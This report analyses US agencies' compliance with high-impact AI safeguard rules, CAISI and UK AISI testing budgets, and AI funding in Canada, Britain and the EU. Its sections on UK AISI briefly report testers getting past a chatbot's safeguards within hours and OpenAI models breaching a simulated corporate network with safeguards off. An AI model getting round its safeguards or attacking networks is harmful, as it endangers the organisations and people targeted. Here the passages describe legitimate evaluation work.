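Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth in disclosed AI uses since 2024 at 69 percent. Global Government Forum puts it at 105 percent because it starts from a lower 2024 total of 1,757. Even the lower figure overstates the spread of AI. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it started listing research projects, according to a spokeswoman in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the 69 percent increase falls to about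 50 percent.

There were 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3 percent of the total. In 2024, under the Biden administration's categories, 351 uses (16.5 percent) needed extra safeguards. NASA's research projects explain part of the drop in share. Without them, the high-impact share would be about 14 percent.

Justice and Homeland Security, two of the departments that missed the deadline, together had roughly 170 of the 445 high-impact uses, based on the percentages Brookings and FedScoop give for each department. That is more than a third of the tools the deadline was meant to cover, although some of those tools weren't yet in operation.

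Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure probably shows how much agencies had left until the last few weeks before the deadline, rather than the failure rate on April 3. The 90 uses at Veterans Affairs equal 20 percent of all 445, so if Brookings had counted them as complete, no more than 80 percent could have been incomplete.

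### Were the tools relabelled correctly?

The Department of Energy was probably right to reclassify the two uses, although the timing suggests that the deadline prompted the change. They were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, and Copilot Studio, which staff use to build chatbots. An assistant that drafts emails for a laboratory isn't normally the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

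Agencies did not relabel AI uses en masse between the 2024 and 2025 inventories either. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of those that had carried one of the Biden administration's risk labels, 175 were still labelled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Eight others gained the high-impact label. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help FBI field offices sort through threats. For more than half of the 32, agencies argued that the AI's output wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision. The Office of Personnel Management later recommended the same reasoning for hiring tools.

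That argument is harder to accept at Health and Human Services, which marked only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact and had deployed neither. One tool it downgraded, built with the data company Palantir, extracts details about parents separated from their children at the border. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the department reasoned that the tool only picks out facts from scanned notices. But if it picked out the wrong facts, staff could lose time following up a child's case, and a caseworker who never opened the original notice would miss the error.

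The department also uses AI on reports about the safety of children who have left its care. In 2024 it listed a tool that would recommend which reports to handle first. A similar 2025 entry describes only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. If the AI no longer ranks the reports, the lower label may be justified. The department didn't answer FedScoop's questions, so outsiders can't tell.

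Even offices in the same department read the test differently. Brookings reports that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) exempted uses whose output wasn't the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Friedler's test would leave less room for evasion, but it would cover many search and note-taking tools, and agencies would have to pay for safeguards on all of them.

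In April, the Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the agencies that listed no high-impact uses. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, reported in September that the SBA had no process for identifying them. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over a $300,000 Palantir pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot was missing from the inventory. Managers said it wasn't high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed.

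The inspector general has the better case, since OMB's rule presumes that AI is high-impact when agencies rely on it to detect fraud. The SBA could not easily rely on the exemption for small pilots, because it announced in July that it was expanding its work with Palantir. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses.

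### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages. Its July inventory update filled in most of the missing safeguard information, but FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that some information had also disappeared.

Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard details it had published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", which exempts it from the full requirements, although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". After months of operational use, the reader hardly seems to be a small, short trial, unless ICE also started using it less widely.

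The department also retired some tools, including ICE's "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. ICE also dropped a résumé screener that it had deployed only in January. The department gave no reason. If it acted because of the deadline, these are the clearest successes of the stop-use rule, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score just hadn't helped ICE as intended.

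Government shutdowns explain some of the delay. A 43-day shutdown in late 2025 and a partial one that had affected Homeland Security for more than 50 days by April took up about a quarter of the year that agencies had to comply. Darrell West of Brookings told FedScoop that this was no excuse because everyone knew the deadline was coming. Agencies had also been working on similar safeguards since March 2024. FedScoop read about 20 of the compliance plans due on September 30, 2025, the day before the first shutdown began, and found that agencies' readiness for high-impact AI was already uneven.

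A shutdown also can't explain the unfinished safeguards for Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration agents use to identify people from photographs. ICE reported in its inventory entry, reproduced in DHS AI Explorer's *US Department of Homeland Security*, that the app went into operation on May 20, 2025, but that its "pre-deployment testing" and impact assessment were both still in progress. When the app launched, OMB's deadline was still more than ten months away, so ICE could finish both later. ICE also said it hadn't tested the underlying models, because Customs and Border Protection owns them.

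### What happened when someone checked

An agency's own account isn't enough, as a review of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) shows. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined the records for five AI uses and found test documents for one. Staff said they had checked data quality in every case, but managers "did not prioritize documenting" the checks, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

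Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the IRS may well have done the checks. But without a record, a new analyst can't repeat a check when the data change, and an outsider can't tell whether it was done carefully. Recording the checks would probably have taken a few days of staff time for each tool, so the missing records seem to reflect priorities more than a lack of money.

The IRS also promised that by November 2026, seven months after the deadline, it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact tools it was already running. Unless it had waivers, it should have switched off any tool that lacked an assessment in April. FedScoop's reports on the deadline and the two inspector-general reviews don't mention OMB ordering any agency to switch off a tool. OMB may have pressed agencies privately, but the public record gives other agencies little reason to fear the rule.

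Such checks may become less common. The average inspector general's office at a Cabinet department has lost 19 percent of its staff since the end of 2024, according to a Partnership for Public Service study reported by Newhouse (2026) in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*.

### Money, tools and staff

Two GAO reviews from spring 2026 help explain what agencies lacked. For the first, on privacy, GAO asked a panel of experts what problems agencies face when they use AI on personal data, then checked whether OMB's guidance addressed 10 of them. The guidance addressed two, staff skills and how to expand AI use with privacy protections in place. It didn't fully address the other eight, including how to audit a model that contains sensitive information and which technical tools can protect the data. GAO also noted that agencies don't always have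 the tools and resources to protect privacy.

This comparison of documents shows gaps in the instructions but doesn't measure how often agencies leaked data. OMB didn't comment on the draft, and GAO lists both of its recommendations to OMB as open. Clearer instructions would be a cheap way to help agencies, because OMB could write them once for all of them.

The second review covered 13 AI purchases at Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. According to GAO's summary, officials had trouble getting data scientists to evaluate vendors' proposals and found AI costs hard to understand. Other agencies may well have more trouble, because GAO chose these four partly for their more mature approaches to buying AI. An agency without data scientists can collect a vendor's test results but will struggle to judge whether the tests were any good.

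GovWin reports that the General Services Administration tested several AI products for reliability before it signed multi-year contracts for USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies, which shows that testing before purchase is possible. All four agencies agreed to GAO's recommendation that they collect lessons from their purchases, but GAO didn't recommend extra money for testing.

Agencies are also short of staff. Brookings counted 318 federal job listings that asked for AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time roles requiring AI expertise from the start of 2025 to its April 2026 report. The National Institutes of Health lost more than 4,000 staff in about a year, leaving roughly 17,000, while its AI uses rose from 82 to 124, according to Federal News Network's *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026). That leaves less staff time to oversee each use, although many were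 still pilots.

The most direct link between cuts and a safeguard comes from the Department of Agriculture, where Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead, said in October that keeping a person in the loop for AI tasks was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. That could be reasonable for routine network maintenance, which may be what Rojas had in mind, but it wouldn't be enough for high-impact AI, where human oversight is a minimum practice.

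None of the agencies in these accounts published what compliance had cost. The nearest figure is Labor's request for $8 million in 2027, which would pay for meeting risk standards for high-impact uses, as well as software licences, computing infrastructure and staff training. Labor listed only one high-impact use in April, so most of the $8 million is probably for adoption.

Veterans Affairs requested $4.7 million. If it spent all of that on safeguards for its 90 deployed high-impact tools, each tool would get about $52,000, roughly a tenth of what the hypothetical benefits agency needed for one. This doesn't show that the department is spending too little, because it may pay for safeguards from other accounts, and the tools can share testers and training.

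Without these cost figures, nobody can show whether better-funded agencies complied more fully. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) expected that they would, because OMB leaves each agency to build its own system of checks. Two agencies fit that prediction: Veterans Affairs, a huge department, filled in its forms, while the SBA, a small agency, barely started. Homeland Security, Justice and Health and Human Services don't fit it, because they were late despite being large.

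Some of the missing steps would also have cost very little. By September, the SBA still hadn't convened its AI governance board. Managers told the agency's inspector general that they had concentrated on computer infrastructure, cloud services and network reliability over the past year.

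## What does it cost a government to test the most capable AI models?

The United States gives CAISI about $15 million a year to test the most capable AI models, and Britain plans to give UK AISI £60 million, or about $80 million. Most of this money pays for people. Once they have built a test, running it can be very cheap. In results published in December 2026, an OpenAI model broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168.

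### Staff, computers and clearances

The Institute for Progress, a think tank that has estimated what CAISI needs, describes what testers have to do. They first design tasks that resemble a real danger closely enough for the results to be informative. They then try to get the model's best performance, which depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and keep working on a long task. Finally, they read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning, partly to check whether it failed because of a mistake in the question.

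NIST's budget request for 2027 shows what such a team looks like. It asks for 34 new posts at CAISI, including five scientists to design evaluations and two senior specialists in attacking computer systems. The technical posts pay $143,913 or $169,279 a year. Because hiring takes time, NIST budgeted for only 25 staff-years in the first year. It would divide the $16.05 million increase like this:

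| Item | Amount ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from outside government | 2.1 |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
| Grants | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.3 |

NIST gives no separate figure for computing, which is presumably spread across several of these items. It also gives none for secure facilities, though CAISI can save money by sharing classified work on weapons with the Department of Energy.

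The table doesn't include access to the models because CAISI doesn't pay for it. Companies give access to their unreleased models by agreement, so even a well-funded institute can have nothing to test.

### CAISI's budget so far

Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in fiscal 2024, and the stopgap law for 2025 broadly repeated the previous year's funding. For 2026, Congress again allowed up to $10 million, as part of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

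CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan covers 2025 and 2026, which is why most accounts put CAISI's 2026 budget at $15 million. The loan was meant for narrower work than CAISI now does, mainly building tests and developing good practices so that agencies could adopt AI safely. Unless other funding replaces it, CAISI will have less money in 2027 than in 2026.

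These are all sums made available, and NIST doesn't publish what CAISI spent. The nearest evidence is for the larger NIST programme that covers AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, which committed $138.6 million of its $154.1 million in new money in 2025, about 90 percent.

### How the $84 million estimate works

The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs at least $84 million a year. It estimated how many people CAISI would need for each job the Trump administration gave it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It based these estimates on conversations with organisations that test AI and on staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI.

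| Work | Yearly cost ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Tracking AI progress and running tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing results, shaping international standards and working with industry | 10.2 |
| Total | 52.0 |

Each person costs about $350,000 a year in this model. That is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal pay scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal costs. The institute then adds managers and support staff, 10 percent for other overheads, and a further 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. Working backwards from the total gives a staff bill of about $64.7 million:

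$64.7 million × 1.10 × 1.18 = $84 million

That would pay for roughly 185 people. Computing would cost only about $5.7 million.

The estimate is less firm than "at least $84 million" suggests, because the institute's appendix gives the same figure as "up to $84M". The estimate also covers everything in the Action Plan, which isn't legally binding and includes promoting American standards abroad. The two rows about tests make up 74 percent of the $52 million, and even those include some work on standards and on foreign AI.

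The $84 million estimate may also be too low. NIST's requested increase works out to about $640,000 per staff-year, compared with about $450,000 in the institute's model. At NIST's rate, 185 people would cost nearly $120 million. Some of NIST's costs are probably for equipment it wouldn't buy every year, so the true cost may lie between $84 million and $120 million.

The institute says $26 million would let CAISI run basic tests for the main dangers and write baseline standards, but would leave it little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

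If the United States devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does, it would spend about $340 million a year. Britain planned to spend £66 million on testing in 2025/26, out of total government spending of roughly £1.35 trillion a year, and the US government spends about $7 trillion a year. The institute's figure of $850 million for the same comparison therefore looks wrong, though $340 million is still more than 20 times what CAISI has.

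### What Congress is considering

The White House asked for $27 million for CAISI in 2027, an $11 million base plus the $16 million increase. That is close to the institute's minimal version. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from June, puts the new total at $28 million, apparently by adding the whole $17 million increase for NIST's AI work to CAISI's base. Almost $1 million of that $17 million is a general adjustment to the 2026 budget, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

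The increase would come while NIST shrinks. The White House proposed cutting NIST's budget from $1.18 billion to $854 million, not counting projects that members of Congress added. Quantum research would lose 32 percent of its funding and biotechnology 35 percent.

Congress hasn't settled CAISI's 2027 funding. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would give NIST's research account $1 billion, but its text sets aside nothing for CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft in November. The opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies but gives no sum for CAISI. Neither bill is law. Stopgap funding runs until December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27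 Appropriations Bills*.

A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on June 25, 2026. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports his view that nobody could yet say exactly how much money CAISI needs.

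Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops such bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. That ceiling may also indicate what House appropriators had in mind for 2027.

An authorized sum is a maximum, so the bill's $20 million could hold funding below the $27 million the White House requested for 2027. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it before the bill advanced.

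The Department of Commerce could do a lot without waiting for Congress. The Institute for Progress estimates that NIST's leaders can decide how to spend about 70 percent of a research account of roughly $1.1 billion. The $16 million increase is about 1.5 percent of that account. But moving the money would mean taking it from other laboratories, which the White House already wants to cut.

### Britain's £360 million

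In April 2023, the British government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology later planned smaller annual sums for the institute, with £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). The £240 million for those four years is part of a £2 billion AI programme, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

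DSIT describes the £60 million as enough "to maintain current operations". That is 9 percent less than the year before. Inflation will reduce its value further by 2030, while the models become more capable and the tests harder to build. DSIT also warns that its actual spending may differ from its figures.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that £360 million of government money backs the institute, but doesn't give a period. The figure is probably the total from the institute's founding to 2030. It can't be a yearly budget because it is six times the planned one, and DSIT's figures for April 2025 to March 2030 add up to £306 million. That would leave £54 million for the period before April 2025, which would mean the institute used only about half of its first £100 million by then.

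Some of the money goes to outside researchers. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grants. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, funds research on keeping advanced AI under human control. In February 2026, the government announced the project's first 60 grants and said the fund totalled £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Because other organisations contribute, the £27 million is not all British public spending and shouldn't be added to the £60 million a year.

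### The two institutes side by side

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $15 million in fiscal 2026, including the loan | £60 million planned for 2026/27, about $80 million |
| Staff | Roughly 30 | Roughly 100 |
| Pay | $143,913 to $169,279 for the technical posts requested for 2027 | Up to £145,000, about $195,000, below senior leaders |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
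| Publication | The administration stopped its model reports in June 2026 | Publishes research but keeps much of it private |

The figure for CAISI's staff is inferred from Transformer's report that UK AISI has more than three times as many people. Transformer also puts British funding at almost six times CAISI's. That ratio fits the British figure of £66 million for 2025/26, but using £60 million gives a ratio of a little over five.

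Both institutes pay far less than the companies whose models they test. The New York Times found that many of UK AISI's staff had turned down pay packages worth millions. They may accept lower pay for a few years out of public spirit, but an institute that relies on short stays has to keep replacing the people who know how its tests work.

Britain's spending has produced more public results. UK AISI told The New York Times that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. It was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to Transformer, Anthropic's published safety documents for Mythos and Fable, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

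That comparison is unfair to CAISI in one respect, because its staff may have found things that neither they nor the companies published. They include some of the strongest technical people in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. In the April budget request, two months before the administration stopped publication, NIST expected CAISI to publish four reports on advanced models in 2027 on its existing budget and eight with the increase. Each extra report would cost $4 million, although the money would also pay for work that is never published.

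### A test that cost $168

UK AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* on December 1, 2026. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that testers can let a model attack without harming anyone. Zero Energy imitated a company's network. Its builders had secured it against attack and had not planted any way in.

Both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

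The conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so the test measured what the models can do, but not how hard it would be for an ordinary customer to make them do it. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. A real company with an alert security team would be a harder target, but the result doesn't show how much harder. UK AISI nevertheless says it supports OpenAI's decision to give both models a "Critical" rating for cyber risk.

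The $168 presumably covers only the use of the model. An hour of a specialist's time costs about the same, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate ($350,000 a year divided by 2,080 working hours). UK AISI's planned budget is about $219,000 a day, which would buy some 1,300 runs at $168 each. So the number of runs hardly affects a testing institute's costs. The expense is in employing people who can build a convincing network, notice a setup error and judge what the result means for a real company.

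Tests also need replacing as models improve. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat UK AISI's small, weakly defended test network. By December, two models had beaten its hardest one, and UK AISI now needs a harder test to tell the next model apart from these two. The Institute for Progress assumed that tests, once built, can run for many years before they need major updates, which would let CAISI move its engineers to other work. That may hold for some dangers, but it already looks too optimistic for cybersecurity, so the yearly cost of building tests is probably higher than the institute allowed.

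### Testing before release

Meanwhile, the US government has given its testers more work. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

Companies had less choice after that. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice.

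Pre-release testing is more expensive than testing on the institute's own schedule, because the institute has to keep enough staff free for whenever a model arrives. If, hypothetically, six companies each submitted two models a year, CAISI would have to finish 12 tests, each within 30 days, and some would overlap. That is three times as many reports as NIST expected from CAISI on its existing budget. CAISI could shorten the tests, but then it would be more likely to miss something.

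Outsiders can't work out what the framework will cost, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The White House prepared its $27 million request before these developments, so even the full amount would fund the job CAISI had in April.

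### Could the companies pay?

The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September could afford $84 million, which is $14 million each if split equally. The New York Times reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic alone might soon be worth $900 billion.

Charging AI companies for testing is difficult because testing is voluntary. Drug companies pay the US Food and Drug Administration large fees to review their products, but they can't sell a new drug without its approval. If CAISI billed an AI company, the company could stop giving it access to models. Fees also wouldn't cover some of the work the government most wants. The 2027 request includes testing Chinese models, whose developers have no reason to pay the US government to look for vulnerabilities in them.

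Donations avoid the problem of refusal but can create a conflict of interest. The EPIC Act, a bill before Congress, would set up a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. OpenAI already contributes to the Alignment Project in Britain. A research fund can probably take such donations safely if the donors don't choose the projects. Taking them would be much riskier for a team that has to report on the donor's next model.

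H.R. 9363 keeps cooperation with industry voluntary, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. If Congress instead made a government test a condition of release, fees would make sense and taxpayers could stop paying for much of the work.

The United States could also rely on Britain, since the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and this would avoid some duplication. But UK AISI depends on American companies' goodwill even more than CAISI does, and a US official deciding about an American model would probably want a test that could use American intelligence.

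### Testing without influence

More money wouldn't give either institute the right to see a model. UK AISI also gets no information about how companies train their best models, which limits what it can learn from the outside. Having skilled testers seems to help an institute keep its access, because companies get free work from people who are very good at breaking their products. UK AISI's testers recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and they pass such findings to the developers. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that the developers "actually strengthen their system with us."

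Davies is describing his own team's work, and UK AISI would make a stronger case if it published how many of the weaknesses it reported remained when it tested again. Still, if a company fixes even a few serious flaws because of a test, the test has had an effect before any official acts on the findings.

CAISI's influence over its own government looks weaker. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw it. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer reports that the evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among White House staff, Cabinet members and business leaders. In April, the White House had removed Collin Burns, the researcher chosen to lead CAISI, after four days in the job.

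Budgets explain only part of the difference between CAISI and UK AISI, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister and whose staff work closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. H.R. 9363 would put CAISI's duties into law, making it harder to close or ignore. Some members of Congress want to go further and move it out of NIST, or even out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth.

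It would cost almost nothing to require officials to read CAISI's results before they block or clear a model, and to record their reasons if they decide against those results. Without this requirement, Congress could raise CAISI's budget to $84 million and get better reports, but officials could still make decisions without reading them.

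## How have other governments funded AI adoption and risk management together?

In April 2024, a month after President Biden asked Congress for the $300 million, Canada's government announced a package for AI adoption and AI safety. It provided the safety money, and Canada had an AI safety institute seven months after the announcement. Britain, the European Union and Australia have also promised money for both aims. All four plan to spend far more on promoting AI than on managing its risks, but they differ in who controls the risk money and what that person can require others to do.

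### Canada

Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced the package nine days before the 2024 budget. The Prime Minister of Canada (2024) listed six measures.

| Measure | Amount (C$ million) |
|---|---|
| Computing for researchers and companies | 2,000 |
| Regional agencies, to support AI start-ups and adoption in sectors such as farming and health care | 200 |
| Help for small and medium-sized businesses to build and use AI | 100 |
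| Training for workers whose jobs AI may disrupt | 50 |
| AI safety institute | 50 |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner | 5.1 |
| Total | 2,405.1 |

Funding for the institute and the commissioner comes to C$55.1 million, or 2.3 percent of the total. Adding the training money would raise the share to 4.4 percent. The lower figure is the better measure of risk management because training reduces a harm that AI may cause but doesn't make any AI system safer.

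The commissioner was supposed to enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill to regulate private companies' AI. The bill died when Trudeau ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, leaving the commissioner with no law to enforce. The safety institute needed no new law and opened in November 2024.

The institute's initial C$50 million covers five years, or about C$10 million a year. The institute is part of the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, but most of its research takes place outside the department. The department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for its minister, describes two research streams. In the first, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a research charity, administers grants for outside scientists. It announced ten projects in June 2025 and two longer ones that November, one on fabricated evidence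 in the courts and the other on AI that handles some dialects badly. In the second, the National Research Council, a government laboratory, has started 13 government-selected projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of AI agents.

Canada's institute therefore mostly funds research, whereas the British institute mostly tests models. The Canadian institute has also joined international testing exercises, contributing work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and signed a C$1 million partnership with the British institute on alignment research. These are examples of work started, and they don't show whether any company fixed a model as a result.

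The institute also has an agreement to work on safety with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds large language models. The department that houses the institute wants to turn Cohere into a national champion. If the institute found a serious flaw in a Cohere model, it would have to report the flaw inside a department that is trying to help Cohere sell the model abroad.

### Canada's later budgets

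Canada's 2025 budget committed nearly C$926 million over five years to public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of that came from the previous government's computing strategy, according to BetaKit's *Minister Solomon*. Adding the budget and the strategy together would therefore count the C$800 million twice. The Dais, a Toronto think tank, calculated that almost 90 percent of the budget's direct AI funding wasn't new.

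Canada committed new money in June 2026 through a national strategy called "AI for All". The total is C$2.3 billion, according to Riehl (2026), *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending*. The largest items in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* are C$700 million for computing, C$500 million for regional adoption programmes, and a C$500 million fund that may buy shares in Canadian AI companies. The safety institute gets another C$50 million, which is 2.2 percent of the total and almost exactly its share in 2024. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI gets the same amount. The strategy also promises a certification scheme for trustworthy AI products and renewed funding for technical standards, but does not include amounts for either.

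Canadian ministers justify the safety money mainly by its effect on adoption. They want the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, and they call low trust and low literacy the "binding constraints". Canada did rank 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. But the strategy also cites a Statistics Canada finding that 78 percent of the firms not using AI don't see how it would benefit what they sell, and better safety testing won't change that. The trust argument is more convincing for the public, half of whom regard AI as a threat to humanity.

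In November 2026, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, opened the next phase of the computing fund that the strategy had enlarged. The fund is now worth C$1 billion. Nichols (2026) reports in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* that the government will pay 80 percent of a recipient's computing costs if the recipient buys from a "sovereign" provider.

To support the government's own use of AI, the 2026 budget, published on November 5, provides C$1 billion to speed up technology projects in departments and C$21.8 million to recruit experts. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, describes the C$1 billion as money for adopting AI and notes that the government is also on course to cut the public service by 10 percent by 2029. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, found no details on which projects the money would support,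 so some of it may go to ordinary software.

A 2019 Treasury Board directive already requires federal departments to assess the impact of automated decision systems, and the June strategy promises to keep a "human-in-the-loop" for meaningful decisions. Both take staff time. If departments buy AI in order to manage with fewer people, they will have less time to check more tools. The budget could have reserved part of the C$1 billion for this work, but neither Pringle nor Osborne mentions this.

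The same budget sets aside C$176.3 million over five years for a new regulator, the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission. It would oversee private-sector privacy and enforce rules for social media and AI chatbots. Its powers would include compelling audits, issuing binding orders and fining companies up to C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue, whichever is higher, according to *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator* (2026). The budget's *Chapter 5* (2026), on safety and sovereignty, lists this kind of work alongside fighting fraud and preparing for disasters.

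The commission would cost about C$35 million a year, three and a half times as much as the safety institute did at first. But Parliament hadn't passed the privacy bill by early November, and the government has said that setting up the commission could take 18 months. Canada has budgeted once before for an AI regulator whose law never passed. Even if the commission opens on time, its planned duties concern companies, while the C$1 billion will pay for AI inside government.

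### The United Kingdom

In January 2025, the British government committed to 50 recommendations in its AI Opportunities Action Plan. Most of the money came from that year's Spending Review, which provided £2 billion for AI. This includes £240 million over four years for the AI Security Institute, or 12 percent of the total.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) controls most of both the AI adoption and risk management budgets. It runs the computing programme, promotes AI in public services and contains the institute. Other departments buy their own AI tools and must fund safeguards themselves.

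A year later, the government judged that it had met 38 of the 50 recommendations. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) graded that "a solid C", or perhaps a B minus. According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), computing capacity for AI rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs in a year, and the target for 2030 is 420. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second. The government had also chosen five "AI Growth Zones" for data centres. AI now helps with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service.

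The government did worse on regulation, having met only half of the recommendations. This does not necessarily mean it neglected safety, because several of these recommendations were meant to get products to market sooner. One led to a consultation on an "AI Growth Lab", where companies could get quicker approval for AI products under supervision. MLex's *Regulatory aspects of national AI plan partially complete, UK govt says* (2026) also lists funding for AI assurance, which means third-party checks of AI systems, and for regulators to improve their use and understanding of AI. The assurance money is clearly for risk management, while the regulators' money could pay for either better inspections or faster licensing.

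The government also counts £68 billion in investment pledged since January 2025. Most of this would come from companies, and pledges may not all be spent, so the total isn't comparable with the institute's budget.

Before the plan, Parliament's auditors had doubted whether departments were ready. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey of 87 public bodies, 37 percent had deployed AI and many others were testing or planning it, but 70 percent said a lack of skills was holding them back. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who examine government spending, reported that 28 percent of central government's computer systems were out of date. Of the 72 highest-risk systems, 21 had no funding for repairs. Departments are supposed to publish records of the algorithms they use in decisions about the public, but they had published only 33 by January 2025.

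The repairs matter for both AI adoption and risk management, because AI tools depend on the data in these systems. Publishing a record takes only a few days of an official's time, so a shortage of money is a much better explanation for the 21 unrepaired systems than for the missing records.

Both reviews describe the position before most of the £2 billion was available. They can't show whether the money has helped.

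### The European Union

The European Union uses law to achieve much of what the other governments try to achieve with funding. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to assess and reduce the risks themselves. The developers pay for most of this work, so that spending doesn't appear in public budgets.

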